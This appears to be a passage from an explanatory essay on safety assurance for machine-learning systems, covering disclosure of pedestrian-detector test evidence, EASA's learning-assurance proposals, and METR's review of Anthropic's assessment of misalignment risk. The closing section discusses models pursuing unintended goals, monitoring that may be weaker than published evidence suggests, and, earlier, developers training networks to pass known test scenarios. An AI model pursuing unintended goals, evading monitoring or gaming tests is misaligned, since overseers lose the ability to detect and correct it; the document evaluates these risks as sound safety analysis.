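Pedestrians bear part of the risk, so they have a reasonable claim to see the evidence too, or to have independent researchers examine it. Manufacturers can fairly object to publishing everything, because recordings show identifiable people and a developer that knew the authority's exact test scenarios could train its network to pass them. But a manufacturer could publish a table of conditions, encounters and misses without revealing anyone's face, the test scenarios or its network's weights.

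### Aviation starts with systems that assist people

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) pays more attention to how developers build a network. It uses the term learning assurance for the planned work that justifies confidence in a trained model. Developers must find and correct errors in the data and training, show that the model meets its requirements, and provide evidence that it works on new inputs and tolerates small changes. They must then verify the version that runs on the aircraft's computer, because converting a model can change its behaviour. Much of this work is also part of AMLAS.

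EASA also expects explanations, and what they must contain depends on who needs them. Engineers and accident investigators need to know how the system produced a result. A pilot needs information that is relevant, reliable and short enough to use in the time available. Neither kind of explanation has to account for every weight, but a misleading explanation could cause an accident if the pilot acts on it.

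In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. The 2025 proposal covers systems that learn from data and either assist a person or work with one as part of a team. It leaves more autonomous systems for later.

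Aviation regulators are starting with functions in which a person can still catch an error, while road regulators already allow cars without a driver. A self-driving car would not qualify if the aviation limits applied on the road, because nobody on board supervises the pedestrian detector. Caution makes sense for aircraft because a well-managed training process is not evidence that the failure rate is as low as aircraft require. Human supervision helps only if the person can notice the error and has time to correct it.

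### A correct conclusion with inadequate grounds

A reviewer can accept the top claim of a safety case but reject the argument for it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did something close to this in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended goals was low.

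METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A favourable result is weak evidence when the methods might miss a higher risk, as is a clean test on recordings that leave out low sun.

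METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the published report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the published report would have had too much confidence in that safeguard.

How long the conclusion remains valid also depends on why the risk is low. Evidence that safeguards work might still apply to a more capable model, although someone would have to check. If the risk is low mainly because current models can't do enough damage, each gain in capability weakens the argument, and Anthropic would need a different argument to reach the same conclusion about a much stronger model.
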